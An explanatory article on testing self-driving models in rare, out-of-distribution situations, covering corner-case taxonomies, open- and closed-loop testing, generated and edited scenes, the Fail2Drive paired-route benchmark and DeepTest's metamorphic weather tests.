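# Testing self-driving models on rare situations with generated and edited scenes

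## What out-of-distribution means for a driving model, and how test scenes are made

A self-driving car uses software to turn camera images, and often radar and lidar (laser-ranging) signals, into a path to follow. Much of that software consists of neural networks that learn from recorded traffic, which is mostly uneventful and includes few trees lying across the road or drivers coming the wrong way. Safety, cost and law prevent anyone from staging such situations in large numbers on public roads, so developers and researchers make them artificially. Some edit photographs of real streets. Others rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions and move the traffic around in it, or use a generative model to produce the whole scene as video. The driving model then plans a path through the scene, and the testers check whether that path was safe.

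A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a driving model if it is unlike the data from which the model learned. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give the idea an exact form. Take the set $D$ of training examples, each a sensor reading $x$ with a label $y$ (for instance, a photograph and a map that marks every pixel as road, car or sky), and let $P_D$ be the distribution of those examples. A new example is a "corner case", the industry's name for a rare and difficult situation, if and only if

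$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0.$$

A semantic corner case is an image that looks familiar except for an unfamiliar object. In a covariate corner case, the objects are familiar, but a condition such as fog changes how the whole image looks.

By this definition, whether a situation is out-of-distribution depends only on the model's training set, not on how often the situation occurs on real roads or how alarming it looks to a person. One earlier taxonomy lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that BMW and Daimler have automated systems that drive only in traffic jams. Likewise, fog is a corner case only for models whose training sets don't include it.

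*Microsoft COCO* (2014) introduced COCO, a collection of labelled photographs that many object detectors learn from. *Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) reprints its class list, which includes bears, elephants, zebras and giraffes but not traffic cones. A detector trained only on COCO may well recognise a bear in a residential street, a textbook corner case, though it may not if the bear is on wet asphalt at night. The same detector has no class for the traffic cones that routinely mark lane closures.

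Driving datasets contain few roadworks, although drivers meet them often. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) note in *ROADWork Dataset* that nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings widely used to train and test models, includes only 19 driven sequences with work zones. They tested two general-purpose detectors, designed to find any object the user names in words, on cones, drums, barriers and similar objects. The detectors scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 in average precision, while detectors trained on the team's own work-zone images reached about 30. That score is still modest, so a model may handle a situation badly even when its training data cover it and it is no longer OOD. Work vehicles and barriers also vary from city to city, so one city's roadworks may be OOD for a model trained on another's.

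Applying the definition takes some judgement because, strictly, every new camera frame is one that never occurred before. Schmidt and colleagues address this by comparing images in the internal feature space of a trained network. For example, they measure the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours in the training set and flag the image if that distance exceeds a threshold. This still requires choosing the features and the threshold. Outsiders who test a commercial model usually cannot inspect its training data, so they can only make an informed guess about which scenes are OOD.

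### Levels of corner case

The most widely used classification sorts corner cases by the level at which the oddity occurs. A group at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen proposed it in 2020, and *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives examples for each level. The table merges the two lowest levels, pixel and domain.

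| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and sensor | The image as a whole, or part of the sensor | Sunlight at the end of a tunnel overexposes the picture |
| Object | A single thing | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Known things in an odd place or number | A storm has dropped a tree onto a city street |
| Interaction | How things move over time | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

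Florian Heidecker and colleagues extended the levels to radar and lidar in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021), and added a layer for uncertainty that comes from the learning method or its data. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), which builds on their scheme, separates hardware faults, such as a dead pixel, from physical effects, such as dirt on the lens. Its scene-level example is people on a billboard, who are familiar objects in a place where they can't step into the road.

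Novelty and danger are separate properties of a scenario at the interaction level. Breitenstein and colleagues call overtaking a cyclist "risky" because it appears in the training data but can still end in a collision. An open railway crossing that is absent from the training data is "novel" and harmless. Only an "anomalous" scenario, like the person behind the trailer, is both unknown and dangerous. A test suite of dangerous scenes therefore does not necessarily test OOD behaviour, since a crash in one of them may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity.

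Whether something is a corner case at the scene level depends on the model as well as the data. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a tree in the middle of the road is a corner case only for a model that associates trees with the roadside. A model that recognises trees equally well anywhere in the image will have no trouble perceiving it, but may still have trouble planning around it. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, examined every collision of the driving model DiffusionDrive in a set of staged encounters. In 95.9% of the collisions, the model had already detected the other vehicle but did not respond adequately.

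### Driving systems, and the two ways of testing them

A modular driving system splits the work among separate programs. One finds the cars, people and lane lines, another predicts where the cars and people will go, and a planner outputs the path the car should follow. Engineers can inspect what each program passes to the next, so after a failure they can often tell whether the system missed a pedestrian or misjudged the pedestrian's speed. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that maps sensor input to a planned path. Developers like this design because it needs less hand-labelling of the steps in between, which makes it easier to scale. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is an end-to-end model built on a network that has already learned from images and text. Developers hope that the network's general knowledge, such as what a worker's "SLOW" sign means, will carry over to driving.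 EMMA, which runs planning and object detection through Google's Gemini model, is an example.

What a test scene must contain depends on the type of driving system. A tester can give the planner of a modular system a list of positions and speeds. An end-to-end model plans from images, so the tester must supply them, and the model is then also tested on any flaws they contain.

Open-loop testing is one of two ways to supply test scenes to a driving model. The model plans on fixed input, recorded or edited, and its plan does not change what it receives next. The usual score is the average distance between the planned positions and those the car actually took in the recording. This score is easy to compute but has known defects. Several paths may be good, but the score rewards only the recorded one. Researchers have also found that, on nuScenes, extrapolating the car's past motion scores well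 without using the cameras. To address the first defect, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had expert raters grade three possible paths per situation from 0 to 10 for *WOD-E2E*, a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. A model gets credit for coming close to a path the raters approved, even if the recorded driver took a different one.

In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, called the ego vehicle, so its actions change the next input. If the car drifts half a metre to the left, the next image shows the road from that position, and the model has to recover. Errors that an open-loop test would score separately can build up into a crash.

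Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give conflicting results. Seyam and colleagues gave DiffusionDrive extra training on 50 scenes generated with the method of Challenger, an open-loop test in which other vehicles pass dangerously close. The model's collision rate on Challenger fell from 1.67% to 0.63%. On NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that stages imminent collisions in reconstructed streets, its collision rate was 37.5% before the training and 38.8% after. The likely reason is that the training targets were the paths from the original recordings, which pass the threatening car without reacting to it. Learning to copy these paths brings the model closer to Challenger's reference answers without making it better at avoiding the car.

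### Why road miles do not suffice

Seyam and colleagues write that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time, which would be about one second per hour. They take the number from Xu and colleagues, who measured distance rather than time. Xu's team used fixed rules and a language model to search logs of 6,391,012 miles automatically. The search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that material. That is about 0.032% of the miles logged, or roughly one mile in 3,100.

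The original figure is a share of miles, not of time, and the two differ where the difficult stretches are slow. It also covers all "long-tail scenarios", which include construction zones, debris and special vehicles as well as cars cutting in, and not all of these bring the car close to a collision. One second an hour is therefore only a rough, order-of-magnitude estimate for the roads that Waymo's cars were driving. A different denominator gives a very different share. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) counted 18,299 possible interactions between pairs of road users in nuScenes and classed 2.1% of them as safety-critical. That still left very few to test on, since the validation set contained only 41 such pairs.

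The scarcity of rare events affects training before it affects testing. A network learns by using a batch of examples to estimate the direction in which to adjust its parameters. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, assume that only a fraction $p$ of the examples carry information about the rare event, while the rest add noise of similar size that cancels out on average. An estimate from all the examples then has at least $1/p$ times the variance of one that uses only the informative examples. If $p$ is one in 3,100, a developer who trains on everything needs about 3,100 times as much data to reach the same precision as one who trains only on informative examples. Liu and Feng acknowledge that real training does not meet these assumptions exactly. They also point out that as a system becomes safer, its own driving supplies fewer critical events.

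For testing, the arithmetic is simple. If a car fails with probability $p$ on each mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs a clean run so long that a car with failure rate $p$ would manage it at most 5% of the time. Setting $e^{-pn} = 0.05$ gives $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, hence

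$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in 10 million miles takes about 30 million miles without a failure. A single failure raises that to about 47 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the exact version of the formula to deaths. American drivers then had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and showing that a driverless fleet does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

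When Kalra and Paddock judged the task impossible, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By September 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). It now drives 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), and at that pace covers 30 million miles in under eight weeks.

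Road miles are still poor evidence about rare situations. The formula applies only while the system and the mix of roads stay the same, and a software update or a new city changes that. The miles are also driven after release, when passengers and pedestrians are already at risk. At Xu's rate, 30 million miles include only about 9,700 long-tail miles, spread over eleven categories of situation. A system with a good average record can therefore still perform badly in particular situations. Loupia reports that Waymo's cars, by the company's own count, had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Two months later, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, the company paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones. Those incidents alone do not establish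 that the construction-zone layouts were OOD for Waymo's models.

### How test scenes are made

The oldest method is the hand-built simulator. In CARLA, an open-source program that runs on a video-game engine, artists have modelled the streets, cars and pedestrians, and the tester writes a script for what happens. Testers usually start with a general description and make it more specific. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) uses three terms for these stages. A functional scenario is a description in words (the car drives fast on a straight road), a logical scenario gives ranges (between 10 and 20 metres per second), and a concrete scenario fixes every value (15 metres per second). The simulator tracks the exact position of every object, responds to the car's actions and can repeat a run with one value changed. But its images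 look like a video game, which is itself OOD for a model trained only on real video.

To make an edited scene, an editor takes a real photograph or video and changes the weather or light, or inserts an object, leaving most of the picture real. These scenes are normally used for open-loop tests, because a photograph doesn't show the view from where the car would be a second later.

Reconstruction software fits a three-dimensional model to a real recording and then renders the scene from new positions. One technique, the neural radiance field, uses a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the program follows the line of sight through the scene and adds up the colours along it, weighting each by the density at that point and by how much light the material in front blocks. Training adjusts the network until the rendered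 pixels match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting instead stores the scene as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids and projects them onto the image, which is much faster. Driving reconstructions often store each vehicle separately from the street, so a tester can delete a car or move it into the wrong lane. Quality drops as the virtual camera moves away from the recorded route, because it begins to show surfaces the original cameras never recorded, such as the far side of a parked van.

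Generated scenes don't have to start from a particular street. Most current generators use diffusion. During training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to real images or video, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To generate a scene, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some noise each time, until a clean picture remains. Text, a road map or boxes marking where vehicles should be can steer each step. Editing tools use the same process on a selected part of a photograph. The process is slow. Seyam and colleagues needed about 1.4 hours of computing on a graphics processor for each 5.4-second clip from six cameras.

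A clip of that sort is fixed once rendered. A world model instead predicts what the sensors will show next, given the past and an action, so the scene responds to the tested model's steering. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors accumulate. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) lists drift and hallucination over long runs among the field's persistent problems. For example, a lorry might slowly change shape, or a lane marking might fade out.

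Developers commonly grade generated video by the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A network trained to recognise actions in video converts each real and each generated clip into a list of numbers. The method then summarises each collection by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$ (how the numbers vary together) and computes

$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

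where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower means more alike. The score compares two collections, so it can miss one impossible clip among a thousand good ones. It also contains no term for the action. A world model that ignored the steering wheel entirely could earn an excellent FVD, provided that its videos looked like traffic.

### Three questions for every case

A synthetic test produces a pass-or-fail result or a score. How useful that result is depends on whether the scene is possible, whether the correct response is known, and whether the model would behave the same way on a real road.

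A model's failure in a physically impossible scene may reveal nothing useful. A pasted-in cow may float above the asphalt, or a scripted car may brake harder than tyres allow. Seyam and colleagues guard against the second fault by having their search adjust the attacking car's acceleration and steering rather than its position. A simple physical model turns these into a path, and the search penalises paths that leave the road or demand unrealistic steering. Even a physically possible scene may be so improbable that a failure in it should barely change an engineer's estimate of the crash rate.

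The correct response to a test scene can be hard to determine. An edited photograph comes with the human driver's recorded path, but the driver took that path in the original scene, without the fog or the fallen ladder. Waymo's graded paths are one remedy. Seyam and colleagues use geometry instead. They fix the attacker's path, search for an escape that clears it by at least 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay, and discard the scene if their solver finds none. This removed 15% of their attacks, in which a crash would have been weak evidence against the planner. The correct response can still be too easy, however. Training on the rule "always brake" gave a closed-loop collision rate of 33.1%, close to the 30.8% from training on the computed escapes, because stopping usually works when there is one hostile car and no cross traffic.

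How well behaviour in a synthetic test carries over to the road depends on the reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in that test and in the matching real one. The gap can make a model look worse or better than it is. A model may brake for a rendering smear that would not appear on a real street, or it may pass because the renderer left out glare that would have blinded it. Zeng and Dong warn that better visual fidelity need not mean safer closed-loop driving. When Seyam and colleagues compared each planner with their simplified stand-in for it, they used only real images, because synthetic pixels might shift the planner's internal features and distort the comparison. Measuring the gap directly requires running the same situation both synthetically and in reality, which is feasible for a foam dummy on a test track but much less so for a wrong-way driver on a motorway.

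## Fail2Drive: why models fail when a familiar route is changed

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much driving models depend on familiar scenes by running the same stretch of road twice in a simulator, with one thing changed. The benchmark, released in April 2026, runs in CARLA, the hand-built simulator in which many research models also learn to drive. CARLA's video-game images are therefore familiar to those models. Its obstacles are familiar too, because the standard CARLA benchmarks test a model on the same kinds of scenario that it met in training, so a high score may reflect memory rather than skill.

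### How the paired routes work

Fail2Drive has 200 routes, on average 219 metres long, on a 100-square-kilometre map of suburbs, industrial districts and countryside. They form 100 pairs. One route in each pair is in-distribution: it uses standard CARLA content, such as a parked car that juts into the lane. The altered route keeps the road, the traffic, the starting points and the destination, but the parked car now stands at an odd angle. The model drives both routes in closed loop, and the difference between its scores measures the effect of the change. (ExceptionDrive applies the same pairing to edited street photographs.)

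Fail2Drive has 17 classes of change, in four groups. In the steering group, the car has to get round something unfamiliar, such as roadworks without the usual warning sign. In the braking group, it has to slow down or stop for something that looks unfamiliar, such as a deer instead of a pedestrian, a stop sign partly covered in snow, or a braking car ahead whose brake lights don't work. The behaviour group calls for responses that are rare in CARLA's training data, such as waiting 60 seconds behind lorries that block the whole road. In the robustness group, the car should carry on as normal, for example when roadworks are in the opposite lane or a bus stop has a picture of a child on it.

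Fail2Drive tested whether the altered routes could be driven by using PDMLite, a rule-based driver that reads the exact position of everything from the simulator. With added rules for the new situations, PDMLite completed 95.3% of the altered routes without an infraction.

Some paired routes, however, differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. When a deer replaces a pedestrian, both routes require the same manoeuvre, so a lower score suggests that the model struggled with the unfamiliar appearance. But a fully blocked road is paired with the same road when empty. Even a model trained on blocked roads might score lower on the blocked route, so the drop combines the effects of novelty and a harder task.

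### How much the models lost

A route counts as a success if the car reaches the end in time with no infraction. The benchmark also reports a driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The team ran seven learned models three times each. Five are end-to-end models that use only cameras, with one to six cameras each: TCP, UniAD, HiP-AD, and the two VLA models Orion and SimLingo. TransFuser++ uses a camera and lidar. PlanT 2.0 is a planner that receives exact object positions from the simulator instead of using sensors.

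| Model | Success, familiar routes (%) | Success, altered routes (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | −24.0% |
| Orion (VLA) | 52.0 | 46.0 | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | −19.8% |
| SimLingo (VLA) | 79.3 | 55.0 | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | −31.8% |
| PDMLite, extended (rules) | 97.0 | 95.3 | −1.8% |

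On the changed routes, the seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. Orion had the smallest relative drop, but it already failed on almost half of the familiar routes, so a small drop is not necessarily a good sign.

For each group of changes, Gerstenecker and colleagues report the harmonic mean of success rate and driving score, which is low if either is low. The next table gives the relative change in this mean for the four models that did well on familiar routes.

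| Group | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Braking | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Robustness | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

The behaviour group has the largest drop, but it also has most of the pairs that compare an obstructed road with an empty one. The steering results are better evidence that models struggle with novelty, because the familiar routes in that group already require the car to go round an obstacle. Results for any single class come from only a handful of routes.

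In the braking group, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% of runs to 33% when snow or stickers covered part of the sign. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far back from the line, which CARLA penalises.

### Objects that fit no category

Many driving models contain a detector that sorts objects into a fixed list of classes. In training, anything not on the list counts as background, so the detector learns to ignore it. It then draws no box around a hay bale in the road, even though the bale is a solid obstacle. Similarly, a detector trained on COCO has no class for traffic cones.

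When Fail2Drive blocked a lane with objects that CARLA's own scenarios don't use, the harmonic means of the four stronger models fell to between 11 and 23 out of 100. TransFuser++ drew no box around one such obstacle, although the obstacle showed up plainly in the lidar data. The detectors in TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to trigger braking for deer and zebras than for pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to place a pedestrian box on an animal's legs, which suggests that models respond to unknown objects that resemble known ones.

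Missing categories cannot fully explain these failures. PlanT 2.0 has no camera detector, yet it scored only 11.7 on the unfamiliar obstacles. On one blocked road, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across its path and still planned to drive at full speed. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a model may observe the relevant object but fail because it gives more weight to static road cues. Adding an "unknown obstacle" class to a detector would help only if the planner had also learned to avoid objects in that class.

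### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A shortcut is a cue that accompanied the right action in training without being the reason for it. In CARLA, roadworks always come with the same sign and cones. A model can therefore learn to change lanes when it sees cones without learning that the purpose is to avoid whatever blocks the lane.

Fail2Drive tested whether models rely on shortcuts by removing parts of the roadworks. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed but the large warning sign stayed. When the warning sign was removed, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 and SimLingo from 76 to 56. A single mailbox on the centre line, where a cone might stand, made PlanT 2.0 swerve although its lane was clear. Shortcuts are the best-supported of the mechanisms here, because removing the cue stopped the manoeuvre and a similar-looking object triggered it.

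Causal confusion is a related error, in which the model treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network can reach a low training error by braking when the light is on. On the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until someone brakes. A network trained on video without the dashboard would have had to learn to respond to the pedestrian.

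De Haan's team explain why ordinary validation misses the problem. The previous moment of the drive influences both the current camera image and the expert's current action, so the two are correlated even where neither causes the other. Held-out recordings of the same expert contain the same correlation, which breaks only when the network's own actions start to produce the next images. The team showed this in the video game Pong by printing the previous action in a corner of the screen. The network given this extra information predicted the expert's held-out moves better than a network without it, but played the game worse.

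Their remedy is to train one network to act on random subsets of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. Alternatively, they ask an expert what to do in the states where the network's actions vary most between subsets. Fail2Drive's altered roadworks are a similar intervention, but they only diagnose the fault. In both cases the network has linked the expert's action to the wrong cause, although cones are not an effect of changing lanes in the way that the dashboard light is an effect of braking.

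### The car's own past motion

Driving models are especially likely to rely on a car's recent motion, because drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one network learned to drive with a record of the car's past positions and an otherwise identical network learned without it. The network with the record predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but it drove only about half as far, 145 units against 269, and collided more often, 6.5 times against 3.4.

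*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the fault. In the inertia problem, a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the copycat problem, a model that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action. Researchers have fixed individual cases, but no fix has worked on another case, and the paper still considers this whole family of problems unsolved.

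Fail2Drive does not test whether the models rely on past motion. They tend to carry on along the lane when a scene is unfamiliar, but they would do this whether they were relying on past motion or had missed an obstacle. To tell these two causes apart, a tester would have to repeat the altered routes while withholding or falsifying the car's speed and history.

### Compounding error

A model that learns by imitation sees mostly the situations that a competent driver gets into. One mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where a second mistake is more likely. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Let $H$ be the number of steps in the drive and $\epsilon$ the probability that the model picks the wrong action in a situation from the expert's own driving. If each step costs at most one point, the expected loss relative to the expert is, in the form given by *Toward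 the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), at most of the order of

$$\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\}.$$

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, $\epsilon H^2$ is 0.01 × 100² = 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the loss would be 0.01 × 100 = 1. The bound therefore allows a model that is right 99% of the time on the expert's route to fail on all 100 steps.

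The square comes from assuming that the model never recovers. The probability that the first mistake falls on step $t$ is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and a model that is lost from then on forfeits the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1),$$

which comes to about 37 steps for these numbers. While mistakes are rare, the sum is close to $\epsilon H^2/2$, so a drive twice as long loses about four times as much.

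This is a worst case because a car that drifts towards the kerb can usually steer back. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews DAgger, a training method in which an expert supplies the right action for situations that the learner's own driving has led to. DAgger replaces $H^2$ in the bound with $\mu H$, where $\mu$ is the largest loss, in steps, that a single mistake can cause if the expert drives from then on. If that is three steps, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 0.01 × 3 × 100 = 3. DAgger has no such advantage where recovery is impossible. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), a learner could master even Ross and Bagnell's own worst-case example from a single demonstration.

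The bound also simplifies by treating each action as right or wrong, whereas a steering angle can be slightly off at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs cases in which a small gap between two paths is multiplied by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a ceiling, which is faster growth than the square of the time.

Fail2Drive offers little evidence of compounding errors, because its routes are short and each contains only one scenario, to make the cause of a failure easy to identify. A car that drives straight into a wall, for example, has made one bad decision. Low scores on longer routes are more suggestive but still ambiguous. SimLingo's driving score is 85 on the short routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark and 22 on Longest6, whose routes are one to two kilometres long. Because penalties multiply, a longer route would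 lower the score even if each mistake were independent of the last.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) comes closer to isolating the problem by adding safeguards one at a time to an unchanged planner, SparseDriveV2, and measuring success over both halves of Fail2Drive. A rule-based check that rejected unsafe paths cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but success fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because the car often had no alternative to braking. Better detection of the surroundings then raised success to 74.0%, and a module that could reverse, creep forward or go round an obstacle raised it to 83.4%. Some of the failures were therefore failures to recover, although the safety check itself had caused some of the stops.

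### What a result in CARLA can support

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to controlled comparisons within CARLA, which is only partly realistic, and do not argue that their results transfer directly to the road. They use a simulator because staging such scenes on real roads would be dangerous and often too expensive, and because it lets them hold everything but the change fixed. They see robustness in CARLA as a necessary step towards robustness on the road, but not enough to ensure it.

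That is reasonable for models that learned to drive in CARLA. If a model fails in the simulator where it trained because a few cones were moved, there is little reason to trust it with the greater variety of real roadworks. The argument is weaker for a model trained on real video, because the reality gap alone might explain a failure in CARLA. Some of the scenes are also improbable, and failures in them should worry an engineer less than failures caused by missing cones. All the models failed when a wall blocked the road, but four of the five walls carried a full-size photograph of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture.

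### Whether vision-language-action models fail less

The general knowledge of VLA models has not yet given them the advantage on Fail2Drive that developers hope for. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared newer models on the altered routes. The learned models with the highest success rates were BridgeDrive (75.0%), TFv6 (70.7%) and BevAD (68.7%), none of which is a VLA model. The team's own VLA model, also called BLUE, reached 59.0%. Sensors account for part of the gap, since BLUE uses one camera while BridgeDrive and TFv6 also have lidar.

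AutoMoT allows a fairer comparison because this VLA model takes its camera and lidar features from TransFuser++. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that AutoMoT's success rate fell from 73% on familiar routes to 55% on altered ones, a relative drop of 24.7%. TransFuser++ fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, a relative drop of 22.2%, so the VLA model was no more robust.

Generating text while driving can make a model drive worse. SimLingo can describe the scene before it acts, and Ling and colleagues tested it with and without this description on the 220 familiar routes of Bench2Drive. The text improved driving on 14.5% of the routes and made it worse on 23.6%. When people walked in the lane ahead in Fail2Drive, SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it hit the pedestrians in 87% of runs. BLUE adds a small network to SimLingo that controls when it generates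 text. BLUE succeeds more often than SimLingo on both the familiar and the changed routes of Fail2Drive, but its relative drop between them is almost the same, at 29.8% compared with 30.6%.

Results are mixed on NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic closed-loop test of dangerous situations. *AutoAgent0* reports that the VLA model AutoVLA succeeded in 29.5% of scenarios, compared with 48.8% for SparseDriveV2 and 21.0% for DiffusionDrive. The test doesn't pair its scenarios with familiar routes, so its scores rank the models but don't show how much novelty hurt each one's performance.

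Vision-language models have been more useful outside the driving network. In AutoAgent0, a general-purpose model chooses the recovery manoeuvre when the safety check has rejected every path, and the full system raised BridgeDrive's success on altered routes from 75.0% to 85.3%. ROSE-Drive uses a small vision-language model to decide when separate programs for tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle should take over part of the control. Before Huang and colleagues tuned anything on Fail2Drive, ROSE-Drive raised AutoMoT's success over both halves of the benchmark from 64% to 82%. The final version reached 89%, but the team had used 68 of the 200 routes to develop it. On the 132 held-back routes, it raised success from 68.9% to 94.7%. AutoMoT's weights stayed unchanged throughout.

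## DeepTest and its successors: changing the weather and scenery of driving images

Fail2Drive keeps the road the same and changes what is on it. An older kind of test keeps both the road and the traffic the same and changes how the whole image looks, so that the same bend appears in rain, in fog or at dusk. The correct steering doesn't change, so if the model steers differently, the model is probably at fault. The tester can find such a fault without working out the correct steering for the new image.

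Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They use it where they have no right answer to compare a program's output with, which they call the oracle problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, explain it with the sine function: a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.73 can still check that a program returns the same value for 0.73 and for 0.73 + 2π. For a driving model $f$, an image $x$ and a change of appearance $T$, the relation to check is

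$$|f(x) - f(T(x))| \le \lambda.$$

The test includes the allowance $\lambda$ because a car can usually take a bend safely at slightly different steering angles. The number of reported failures depends on the value chosen for $\lambda$. Suppose adding fog to five photographs shifts a model's steering by 1, 2, 4, 9 and 16 degrees. For the same model and images, the tester reports three failures with $\lambda$ at 3 degrees, one at 10 degrees, and none at 20 degrees.

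### From image filters to learned weather

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tried the method on three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving contest run by Udacity, an online school. The networks, named Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, compute a steering angle from road images and do not control speed or braking. The team altered the images in nine ways. Seven were simple operations such as brightening, blurring or rotating, and the other two added fog or rain with Photoshop filters. A search program also combined the changes to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible, on the theory that this exercises more of what the network has learned. Support for the theory is mixed, since the share of active neurons correlated strongly with the steering angle in Epoch (0.78) but only weakly in the other two (about −0.1).

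DeepTest's relation differs slightly from the one above. It compares the model's angle on the altered image, $\theta_T$, with the human driver's angle, $\hat\theta$, and scales the allowance by the model's mean squared error (MSE) on the unaltered images:

$$(\hat\theta - \theta_T)^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}.$$

Steering angles run from −25 to 25 degrees, and the team divided them by 25. Chauffeur's MSE on this scale was 0.06, so $\lambda = 5$ allows a squared error of $5 \times 0.06 = 0.30$, or an error of $\sqrt{0.30} \times 25 \approx 13.7$ degrees. The table shows how the total number of failures across the three networks depends on $\lambda$.

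| $\lambda$ | Error allowed for Chauffeur | Failures in rain | Failures in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 5 | 13.7° | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19.4° | 63 | 2,801 |

At $\lambda = 5$, the team counted 6,339 failures over all types of change, of which 4,112 (65%) came from Rambo on images with the fog filter. The counts are a poor way to rank the networks because a less accurate network is allowed a larger error before a failure is counted. The limit was 17.7 degrees for Epoch and 12.5 for Rambo. Errors are also measured against the human's steering angle, so a frame that the network already got badly wrong in clear weather can count as a failure even if the fog made no difference.

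Tian and colleagues looked through the failures and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe, though they call this judgement subjective. They also saw that some alterations change the correct steering, since a photograph rotated by 30 degrees may show a different bend. They therefore left out any simple alteration that raised the network's average error by more than a set amount. This removes misleading images, but it would also remove a valid alteration that the network handles badly.

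Training Epoch on some of the altered foggy and rainy images reduced its error on the rest from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test images came from the same filters, so the result is only weak evidence of how Epoch would perform in real fog.

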